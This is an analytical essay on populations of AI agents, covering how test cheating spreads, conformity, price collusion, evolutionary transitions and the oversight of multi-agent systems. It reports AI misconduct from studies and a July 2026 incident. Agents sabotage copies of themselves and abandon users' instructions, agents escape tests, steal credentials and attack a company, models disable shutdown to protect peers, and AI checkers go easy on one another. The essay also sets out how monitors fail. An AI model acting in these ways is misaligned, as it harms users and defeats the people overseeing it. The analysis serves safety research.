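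The formula also helps explain Vaid's results. An accepted label raises a, while a warning lowers it. A faulty test brings honest successes close to zero, so nearly all successes are cheats. Impossible tasks, which led many of OpenAI's agents to the message board in July, would have the same effect. Cheating should therefore spread most easily when agents see many examples of it, believe the system accepts it and have few honest ways to succeed.

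Selection can then spread a habit further. Hu and colleagues asked several models to act as managers and assign tasks to coders based on their past work, including which submissions had passed. Some of the managers chose a coder that cheated more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. Managers can therefore give a cheating coder more work, and more influence on other agents where agents share their code, even if the managers don't cheat themselves.

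### Agreement without a reward

Groups of agents can also settle on a shared choice when neither option is better. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a study that had just appeared in *Science Advances*. The study's preprint is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. One agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the researchers neither rewarded agreement nor asked for it. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option followed the formula

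P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

where m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. With a 60–40 split, m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3.5, it joins about 80 per cent of the time and the majority grows quickly.

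For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. The estimated limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, because the researchers timed only one run in the preprint in which 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement. They inferred from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force at 1,000 agents that even larger groups of it could agree. These models are long out of date, and De Marzo told Öz that the results do not show agents working together on complex tasks.

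An earlier experiment did reward agreement, but only between pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a group, yet with three of the four models the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. An agent that remembers its last few partners' choices does well to copy them, so a group-wide convention can arise without any agent aiming for one.

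A shared choice can outlast the agents that caused it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two political or social positions. On one question, Gemma 3 27B agents always converged on the same side when they started evenly divided. The researchers then added 35 agents that always supported the other side, and the group switched. It stayed there after the 35 left, although no agent remembered them, because seeing one another's current positions was enough to keep the majority in place. On renewable energy, even adding 225 agents that never changed their position produced no lasting change, because the model's own preference was too strong.

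The size of a group affects which convention it adopts. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that small groups running on one model could settle on either of two words, partly by chance, whereas sufficiently large groups that reached agreement always chose the same one. The size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Very large groups running on one model may therefore differ too little in their conventions for selection between groups to have much effect. This finding doesn't show whether a group can pass its conventions on to new groups.

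### Why acting alike can cause failure

Agents can do all of this copying without cooperating. An agent that copies a cheat or joins a majority may benefit only itself, or nobody. In many of Vaid's experiments, the teammate's work was a planted file, so there was no teammate to help. A better sign of cooperation would be an agent changing its behaviour depending on whether another agent stands to gain.

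Similar behaviour can make it harder for agents to work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their separate branches of the code. In another, agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

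Agents can also agree on a decision without sharing relevant information that only some of them have. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

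When agents want the same scarce resource, they do better if some hold back. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one to six units. The agents ran on very small, old language models, which predicted the next round's demand from recent figures. Each main setting ran for 500 rounds with 20 different random starting points.

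When capacity was below about half the number of agents, varied agents that learned from experience overloaded the system more often than agents that each flipped a weighted coin. With more capacity, the learning agents almost never overloaded it. Adding "tribes" reduced overload when capacity was low and slightly increased it when capacity was high. But Johnson wrote the program that sorted agents into tribes, so the experiment is not evidence that agents form tribes on their own.

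The scoring rule may explain much of this pattern. An agent gained a point if it requested and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. With seven agents and a capacity of two, two requests give the group a total of 2 − 5 = −3 points, while three requests overload the system but give the group 4 − 3 = +1. With a capacity of four, four requests fit and give +1, while a fifth overloads the system and lowers the total to −3. The group therefore scores best by overloading the system when capacity is below half the number of agents and by avoiding overload when capacity is above half. Johnson's results changed direction at roughly that halfway point.

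Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, used the same scoring rule with commercial models in 43 runs of three or four agents. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, compared with about 26 to 31 per cent for independent weighted coin flips. The runs also differed in other ways, so the gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size. Both groups still did much worse than the coin flips, probably in part because similar reasoning led the agents to the same choice at the same time.

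### Teamwork, price-fixing and sabotage

Claude agents coordinated when their work was easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The group also used about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both methods covered, they used a similar amount of text per flaw.

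Agents did worse when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. In the largest groups, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these changes made it into the game. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, largely because they seldom worked on the same files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes in. All the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

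Agents agreed on prices much more easily. Three to eight Claude sellers with identical costs had instructions to maximise their own profits. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge matching prices if they competed closely.

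Claude agents could also work against copies of themselves. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Over four hours, agents shut down one another's processes, locked accounts and disguised their own code as someone else's. Sharing weights did not prevent this, because the agents had different goals and only one could succeed.

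The outcome depended heavily on the model. In 120 runs per model, most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. Among Mythos 5 agents, 98 per cent of conflicts ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions so that the winner could finish.

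## When a cooperating population becomes a unit with goals of its own

The Claude agents that held a contest and let the winner finish had settled a conflict, but any of them could have done its task without the others. A muscle cell depends on the rest of the animal. Its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm, so biologists treat the animal as the individual and the cell as a part of it. A group of AI agents would have to change in several ways to count as an individual in this sense.

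### What a major transition needs beyond cooperation

*Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) defines a major transition as a change in the level at which natural selection acts. It does not specify what the population is made of, so the definition can apply to software if something in the software reproduces and varies.

West and colleagues set two conditions for a cooperating group to become a single unit. Members that could once reproduce alone must now be able to reproduce only as part of the group (mutual dependence), and the group must have so little internal conflict that it behaves like a single individual. Many successful cooperators fail at least one of these conditions, and human societies fail both. Social aphids have little conflict, but the breeders can manage without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5 to 14 per cent of them compete to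 become queens, which is wasteful for the colony.

A transition also needs groups that reproduce as groups. In the example of the two groups of ten, a group mattered only because it affected how many offspring its members left. Szathmáry requires the new units themselves to multiply, vary and pass on their differences. One model of early life shows how this could work. Several kinds of gene lived together in compartments that grew and split, with no genes moving between them. Each split divided the genes at random, so some compartments got a better balance than others and split again sooner.

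Within a compartment, a gene that copied itself faster could still outcompete its neighbours. Chromosomes largely prevented this because linked genes are copied together. In the model, chromosomes spread even though a longer chromosome takes more time to copy than a separate gene. Linking genes is a form of repression of competition, which means any arrangement that stops members of a group from gaining by making other members worse off. Honeybee workers do something similar when they destroy eggs laid by other workers.

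West and colleagues think that repressing competition has mattered less often than one might expect. Complex multicellular bodies evolved only where cells stayed together after dividing, so the whole group was a clone. Insect societies with permanent castes evolved only where the parents reproduced asexually or mated for life. With lifelong monogamy, a helper is as closely related to its full siblings as to its own offspring, so it passes on more of its genes by helping if it can raise more siblings than offspring. These groups had little competition to repress. A larger benefit from helping cannot make up for lower relatedness, because it can make helping worthwhile but does not remove the conflict.

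Division of labour usually comes after the group has formed, at least when the members belong to one species. It increases the group's output when effort brings accelerating returns. Suppose a member that spends a share x of its time on a task produces x² units. Two members that each divide their time equally between two tasks produce 1 unit in total, but if each takes a different task, they produce 2. If output instead rises with √x, dividing their time gives 2.83 units and specialising still gives 2. Specialists may eventually lose the ability to do anything else. The queens of some termites can no longer feed their own young, and their workers can no longer reproduce. West and colleagues found almost no research on why such abilities disappear.

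### When a group can be said to have a purpose

Selection between groups can make cooperation common without making the groups well designed. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) asked when biologists are justified in describing a group as if it were trying to maximise its own success.

They wrote the group's supposed aim as an optimisation problem, where the solution is whichever of the group's possible behaviours gives it the highest expected number of offspring. They then looked for six links between this problem and the changes that the Price equation predicts. For example, one link is that no rare variant can spread if every group is already doing as well as possible, and another is that some variant can spread if all the groups are doing equally badly.

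All six links hold for groups of clones. Four hold when members differ genetically but competition within the group is completely repressed, so that all members have equal expected success. None is guaranteed when members differ genetically and can compete with one another. Gardner and Grafen therefore reject the common view that any response to selection between groups is an adaptation of the group.

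Repression is not quite enough, as a small example shows. Suppose two partners earn 10 each with an old method and 15 each if both switch to a new one, but only 9 each if one switches alone. They always earn the same, so neither can gain at the other's expense. If the partners are clones, a mutation for the new method appears in both, and they earn 15 each. But if partners meet at random, a rare mutant nearly always meets a partner using the old method, and both earn 9. The better method then dies out unless more than one in seven individuals already use it.

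Gardner and Grafen also conclude that policing is a cause of group adaptation and cannot itself be a group adaptation. Until something has suppressed competition within a colony, the colony is not yet a unit whose good can explain its traits, so the colony's good cannot explain why policing evolved. Honeybee workers may instead destroy other workers' eggs because doing so benefits their own relatives.

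No real group is entirely free of internal selection, so some groups come close to meeting the conditions, but none meets them fully. How close a group comes can depend on the trait. West and colleagues give the example of the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies act like one individual when foraging or removing waste, while the queen and workers are in conflict over how many males and females to raise. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* points out that the links between selection and optimisation can be understood in two ways, with different implications, so which groups qualify is open to dispute.

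The 2009 model left out permanent castes, although insect colonies are the best-known candidates for superorganisms. Twyman and Gardner (2026) included them in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, which models a colony where only the queen reproduces. This removes selection within the colony, and all six links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers have any control, however, one of the links means little unless they are related to the queen, because a colony could otherwise succeed through its workers' traits and pass none of them on.

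### Bacterial mats that evolved a life cycle

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tried to observe the beginnings of a transition in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Its cells can glue themselves together into a mat on the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Producing the glue slows a cell's growth, so mutants that stop producing it multiply faster, but they weaken the mat until it collapses.

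The researchers let surviving mats replace those that had failed, and compared two ways of starting a new mat. In one treatment, they removed the cheats and started the new mat from glue-making cells. In the other, they started it from the cheats, so a lineage could continue only if its cheats later gave rise to glue-making cells.

When cheats founded the new mats, selection favoured lineages that could switch between the two cell types. The mats became better at producing new mats while their cells became worse at multiplying. This divergence did not appear when the researchers removed the cheats. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares the cheats in such a life cycle to an animal's germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm.

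The researchers helped create this life cycle by deciding when a mat had failed and which cells would start the next one. A developer can create the same conditions for AI agents by discarding and restarting whole groups.

### Which conditions groups of AI agents meet

Gardner and Grafen's result for clonal groups relies on selection between groups that differ genetically. It is therefore a misleading guide to ordinary training, even though copies of one model resemble clones in having the same weights. Individual rewards discourage self-sacrifice even between exact copies.

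A team reward comes closer to repression of competition, since no member can earn more than another, but it can fail in the same way. Suppose two copies face the choice between the old and new methods, and each tries the new one with probability p. Trying it changes an agent's expected reward by

15p + 9(1 − p) − [9p + 10(1 − p)] = 7p − 1

If p starts below one seventh, training makes the new method even rarer, although both agents would gain by switching to it together. A developer would see the advantage by comparing a team that always used the new method with one that never did.

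Most groups of copies end when their task does and leave no successor. If a developer restarts a successful group, the new one inherits the weights exactly, but it inherits files and conventions only if someone preserves them. Groups running on the same weights may also differ too little for selection between them to have much effect. Copies can divide up their work, as the trained organisations in *Avalon-M1* did, but each copy can usually play any role and none needs the others to run again. All copies depend on data centres and people, but the dependence that matters is on other members of the group. West and colleagues give the example of a lion, which depends on zebras even though they are not part of its group.

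Teams that mix different models are more like the partnership between an archaeon and a bacterium that produced the complex cell. Szathmáry calls such transitions egalitarian, in contrast to fraternal transitions, which join similar units. He suggests that fairness in reproduction does for egalitarian partners what kinship does for relatives. Users can copy a successful team, including its instructions and roles, and can give every member the same reward. But each model's developer can update, sell or withdraw it separately, so the members' fates are not tied together. A specialist may be useless without its current teammates, although the user can often replace those teammates.

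Rival sellers meet none of the conditions, even if both charge high prices. The pair produces no new pairs, each seller keeps its own profit, and either can stay in business without the other.

Agents in evolving lineages reproduce and pass on traits, but usually as individuals, whereas a transition requires groups to do so. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) discusses one example in detail, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. The agents vary and compete individually to leave descendants, but a developer could apply the same method to whole teams.

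| Condition | Copies of one model | Mixed teams | Market rivals | Evolving lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups that vary and reproduce** | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly, if the units are teams |
| **Inheritance at group level** | Met, for the weights | Partly | Absent | Partly, if the units are teams |
| **Repression of competition** | Partly, with a team reward | Partly, with a team reward | Absent | Absent |
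| **Division of labour** | Partly | Met | Absent | Absent |
| **Mutual dependence** | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |

A team of copies that a developer rewards, selects and restarts as a whole would come closest to a transition. Muir selected caged hens in roughly this way, though his hens were not clones. Selection could make such a team very well adapted, but only to whatever the developer's scorer measured, and the developer would still decide which teams had successors.

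### Is evolvable AI domesticated or feral?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026) that people may lose this control over which agents get copied. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that copy themselves best become common. In Tierra, a sealed simulation where small programs competed for memory and processing time, such selection led some programs to evolve into parasites and others to exploit the parasites.

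*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes its strongest argument about imperfect control. It compares attempts to contain self-copying AI with antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that a clean-up deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of a rare variant that is better at hiding. Each clean-up then multiplies the ratio of the variant to ordinary copies by ten. If one copy in a thousand is the variant at first, about half will be after three clean-ups, as long as the survivors grow back each time.

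Müller and his co-authors also doubt that the history of animal breeding is reassuring. Farmers selected for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect whether a person can control the animal, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might affect whether people can control it.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to *PNAS* in July 2026 that AI is domesticated, not feral. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry explains that the difference depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them roam freely. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts as a breeding programme, since people chose the tests that determine which agents have descendants. Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls the copying of openly released models, which users and hobbyists modify for their own purposes. Boudry answers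 that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of separate breeders, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes one selfish type less likely to take over.

The facts better support Boudry's position in this exchange. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 did not reproduce. OpenAI decided which model to run and how many runs to start, and nothing the agents did on the message board produced descendants.

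But controlling reproduction does not guarantee control over the result. The breeders who selected individual hens chose which birds would mate, and still ended up with birds that pecked one another more. Likewise, OpenAI's control over its models did not keep the agents from attacking another company. Boudry accepts that people can breed for harmful traits, deliberately or for profit, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. The hens are a more worrying case because nobody wanted the trait. Boudry also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control, but this is weak evidence about agents that can run code on other people's computers.

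The two sides also disagree about deception. According to Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Müller and colleagues replied in print that deception already emerges from training. Boudry counters that a deployed model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on the deception. That is a fair point about deployment, but during training, any behaviour that fools the scorer earns reward and becomes more common, which is a form of feedback even though no agent leaves offspring.

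In practice the positions are not far apart. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects that some will eventually escape or that somebody will release them. Boudry thinks the likely result is a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues think the stakes are much higher, because AI could change faster than any biological parasite. It could inherit improvements within a lifetime and even design them.

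Competing companies produce varied AI systems, copy what works and drop what doesn't. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the broader claim that this already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The best objection in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, is that sheepdog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal success, so these don't by themselves imply selfishness. What evolves depends on what succeeds, and customers mostly pay for systems that do as they are told. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where buyers cannot tell a helpful system from one that only looks helpful.

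Even if self-copying AI escaped, that would not be a major transition in the sense used here. Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans, and the *PNAS* paper describes a possible shift in what evolution acts on. But a population of selfish programs that displaces its rivals has not joined with them to form a larger individual. Tierra's parasites likewise exploited their hosts instead of combining with them.

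### Could humans and AI form a single individual?

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises an argument by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day join and evolve as a single unit. Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information. The early signs they mention include AI's influence on how people choose partners and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

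*Autogenic transitions in individuality* argues that humans and AI would form a new individual only if the combination itself had offspring that resembled it. Reliance on AI is not enough, because people also rely on language and tools without forming new individuals with them. Rainey describes a hypothetical society that gives every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Differences between human-AI pairs could then pass from parents to children, and selection could act on the pairs.

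The best objection is that companies replace AI models within months, while human generations last decades. A system derived from the parents' system would have to preserve some distinctive feature of it through dozens of replacements. If most families used the same few models, there would also be little variation for selection to act on. Rainey calls the analysis speculative and does not claim that any such inheritance exists today.

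Rainey's example of businesses avoids the problem of slow human generations. Firms vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. If a firm stored its routines and its training and decision-making methods in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new firm, which would then recruit its own staff. Market competition might favour the combinations of firm and AI that reproduced most faithfully, and those firms might keep the employees who complied best with the AI's routines. Rainey compares the employees to mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but have lost most of their genes and their independence.

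This route is more plausible because franchises already copy a business method from one site to another. But the owner decides whether to open another branch, and employees can leave for other jobs. A transition would require both the owner's control and the employees' independence to weaken a great deal.

### What a group-level goal would be

A group might acquire a goal without undergoing a major transition. Hammond and colleagues treat new capabilities and new goals as separate kinds of emergent agency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents among four possible routes to AI that outperforms whole human organisations. Such a collective could be extremely capable and still do only what its users had asked of each member.

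A group-level goal has to be more than the sum of the members' own aims. If a hundred agents each try to pass a test, the group will tend to produce many passes, but the agents' individual aims already explain that. If the agents kept a shared channel open even when that meant fewer of them passed, and continued to do so as members joined and left, a group goal would explain their behavior better than their individual aims would.

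Boudry would resist the word "goals" here. *What Does AI Want?* describes the goals of evolved creatures as lasting drives tied to a self and to self-preservation, and a program's goals as narrow targets that depend on context. On that view, a group without a history of selection has no interests to pursue. The definition used here is weaker, and a group meets it if attributing a goal to the group helps predict what it does. Four tests are useful, though each can mislead when used alone.

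If a group has a goal, it should keep pursuing it after newcomers replace the original agents. The sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* fail this test, because their high prices largely disappeared when the researchers gave them new partners. But persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal, since De Marzo and colleagues' groups of 50 agents kept a new majority position after the agents that had introduced it left, simply because each agent followed the current majority.

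If a group has a goal and its usual route to an outcome is blocked, it should find another way to reach that outcome. Returning to an earlier state does not count as evidence of a goal, since simulated prices often returned to their starting point even when sellers responded at random. The evidence is better if the group reaches the outcome by a method that it has not used before and that none of its members were instructed to try.

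When an agent acts against its own score, its behavior bears directly on whether the group's aim is just the sum of its members' aims. But the agent may wrongly believe it has nothing to lose, or may be doing what another agent asked. An observer therefore needs to know both what the agent believed about its score and what happened to that score.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and their group continues a project only if the choices match. Knowing one choice gives 0 bits of information about whether the project will continue, while knowing both gives 1 bit. Researchers use the term "synergy" for information that is available only from the combination.

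*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied measures of this kind to groups of agents playing a guessing game. The agents could not communicate. Each chose a number, and the group learned only whether the total was above or below a hidden target. With basic instructions, the groups showed synergy over time but coordinated poorly towards the target. Giving each agent a different personality made them behave in consistently different ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their choices complemented one another in a way that served the shared objective.

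Riedl's experiment shows that prompts can turn a collection of agents into a group that an observer has to study as a whole. It does not show a group forming a new goal, because Riedl had given every agent the target. Synergy can also be present without any goal, as it is in a safe that needs two keys to open.

### Was the message board a higher-level entity?

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026 produced an entity above the agents, which Grinbaum names the Board. It has four features: nobody designed it, it outlasted individual agents, it contained different roles, and its rules and requests changed what agents did. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, meaning that agents together create an order that then acts on each of them as if it came from outside.

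Grinbaum makes modest claims about the Board, comparing it to a queue or a market. It had no fixed membership and no single procedure for making decisions. Grinbaum also warns that people turn many small interactions into a story with a main character. Within days of the investigators' report, news articles described a "swarm" and a "hive mind". The paper's title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels descend on Mount Hermon and bind themselves there by an oath. The agents' records contain no such founding act, but Grinbaum expects people to add one in later accounts.

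The evidence for the four features is good, since later agents did take over projects and follow rules that earlier agents had started. But a queue has most of these features too, and it has no goal of its own. Nobody needs to design a queue, it outlasts the people in it, and it affects where newcomers stand. The features therefore show that the agents formed a social order, but not whether that order had a goal.

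The board only partly passes the replacement test. Work continued when the founder handed it to a coordinator with a larger budget, but the record covers less than a week. Agents also returned after OpenAI erased an earlier board, but the new board's founder apparently didn't know about the earlier one, which suggests that a habit had reappeared rather than that the same group had continued.

When one line of research failed, agents tried others, and their search for information about the scorer eventually led them to attack an outside company. The population seemed to be pursuing a goal by new means, but that goal was probably close to the sum of its members' individual aims, because nearly all the agents whose reasons the investigators sampled wanted the information or access to the scorer for themselves.

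The strongest evidence for a goal beyond those aims is the volunteers who risked their runs, several of whom named the collective or their peers as a reason. Grinbaum reads this as a sign that interaction had changed the agents' goals. That reading fits what the agents said, but it is a weaker explanation of what they did, because many believed their runs were already worthless and some may have mistaken a recruiter's request for an instruction.

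Grinbaum does not measure whether the agents together carried information about the board's future that no single agent carried. Researchers with the full record could test how well one coordinator's messages predict the board's next projects, and whether adding other agents' messages improves the prediction. If the coordinator's messages alone predicted the projects almost as well, the board would look more like agents following a leader. If only the combined messages predicted them, the group would need to be studied as a whole, although it might still have no goal of its own.

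## What this means for testing and overseeing AI agents

A population of agents can cause harm whether or not it has a goal of its own, but most safety tests examine one model at a time. A developer who relies on these tests may approve every agent and still end up with a population that misbehaves too often.

### When no agent changes but the average rises

Suppose a developer runs equal numbers of two variants of an agent. One breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its runs and the other in 5 per cent, so the average is 3 per cent, below the developer's limit of 4 per cent. After each round, the developer copies the agents that scored best. The second variant gets 1.5 times as many copies as the first, perhaps because breaking the rule sometimes raises its score.

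| Round | Share of the second variant | Average rate of rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 50% | 3.0% |
| **1** | 60% | 3.4% |
| **2** | 69% | 3.8% |
| **3** | 77% | 4.1% |
| **4** | 84% | 4.3% |
| **5** | 88% | 4.5% |

The population exceeds the limit in the third round. If the developer tested both variants again, one would still break the rule in 1 per cent of runs and the other in 5 per cent. The whole change in the average comes from the selection term of the Price equation, which is 0.4 percentage points in the first round. Cadotte (2026) proves related results in *Evolutionary AI Control* for populations whose agents create their own successors. One result is that selection can push an average above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed.

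Tests of single agents also miss behaviour that depends on other agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* similarly reports that models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present.

Communication adds a further problem, because one agent can share a rare discovery with all the others. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A developer who tests 100 isolated agents has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one get out. With 1,200 agents, that chance rises to about 70 per cent, and if they share a message board, an agent that finds a way out can tell the others how.

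### AI systems that check one another

Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another's work, or have two systems compete to expose each other's mistakes. Both methods depend on the systems not cooperating with each other, but they can end up cooperating even if neither intends to deceive anyone.

One reason is that a checker's reward may favour leniency. Suppose it gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the answers it checks are right with probability p. If it cannot tell which are right, accepting everything earns more than rejecting everything whenever p is above one half. The designer could add a penalty λ for accepting a wrong answer, but accepting everything still earns more unless

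λ > 2(2p − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11 points, and with p at 0.95 it must exceed 36. Deterring a checker from being lenient therefore takes a larger penalty when the agents are more competent. *PROVE* (2026) gives the same threshold of about 11 for a game in which agents should refuse claims that come without evidence. Agents that refused these claims were usually told they were wrong, because most of the claims were true. They gradually began accepting them, but only in later episodes, so a short test would have missed the change.

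Checkers may also favour work that resembles their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that AI monitors judge the same action more favourably when the context implies that they took it. This can have similar consequences to collusion, though it isn't collusion. A second checker also helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both, and if they always make the same mistakes, the second checker adds nothing.

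A more direct threat is that a checker might protect the system it checks. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how often five models acted as if another agent's welfare mattered, for example by comforting a subagent after hostile comments or giving up places in a shared computing queue. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most often overall. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own model families better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated its own family worse. Averaged across the settings, the rate of this behavior differed by at most 13 percentage points between own-family and other-family recipients.

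Oversight often involves restricting, modifying or shutting down a system, so an agent that regards these as harms may have a reason to obstruct oversight. When Cassel and colleagues asked models to build experiments that might distress another model, some models added unrequested protections, such as a way for the other model to leave. The researchers saw no covert sabotage. By contrast, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes took misaligned actions to protect a peer, including disabling shutdown processes. The models had only been told about past interactions with that peer, and they protected cooperative peers most.

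The two studies used different models and situations, so they do not give a single estimate of the risk. Cassel and colleagues stress that an agent may help another for reasons other than concern for its welfare, and that nobody has yet shown that such concern leads to collusion in current models. The favouritism is still a reason not to assume that a checker from the same model family as the agent it checks will be neutral.

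The investigation of the July 2026 incident is a less dramatic example of unreliable checking. According to Semafor, one AI analyst did not identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the agents' own unauthorised message board. Nothing indicates that the analysts were trying to protect the agents, but they gave weight to permission that the agents had granted one another.

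### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can safely use very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some systems would propose plans, others would look for faults, and people would choose. But the systems might all collude against the people.

Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. They can make it harder by using many systems with different histories and opposed tasks, limiting communication, and assigning one-off decisions rather than repeated rounds in which systems observe one another's choices. Collusion is also harder when a single refusal can expose the rest than when it can succeed without every system. Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer such designs too, because competing proposals improve quality and varied critics catch more errors.

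Suppose a deception succeeds only if all 20 checkers join in, and each would do so with probability one half. The chance of success is about one in a million if they decide independently, but one half if they always decide alike. Drexler's case therefore depends more on independence, and on one refusal being enough to stop the deception, than on the number of systems.

Critics reply that 20 systems far more capable than people could all gain by cooperating and might find a way that their designers had not considered. They might not need to communicate if each could predict the others' reasoning. Giving them different goals does not solve this, since they can still benefit from a deal unless one's gain is always another's loss. Drexler answers that general claims about clever entities are not enough to rule out a promising approach, and that a system can excel at a bounded task without having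 any wider aim to bargain over. An intermediate view is that careful design can prevent collusion in large, varied groups, but that collusion becomes likely between just two very capable systems.

Drexler makes a good case that collusion is not inevitable, but no available test can confirm the claim that designers can "readily" avoid it among superintelligent systems. The OpenAI incident also shows why having many agents is not enough to prevent collusion. Some refused to join the attack, but their refusals did not stop the others, and none alerted a human.

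Evidence about several of Drexler's conditions comes from markets, where the systems are much less capable. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices repeatedly. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" sellers to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
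|---|---|
| **Two patient sellers** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two short-sighted sellers** | about 0% |
| **Two sellers with unequal access to past prices** | 7% |
| **A larger and a smaller model** | 21% |
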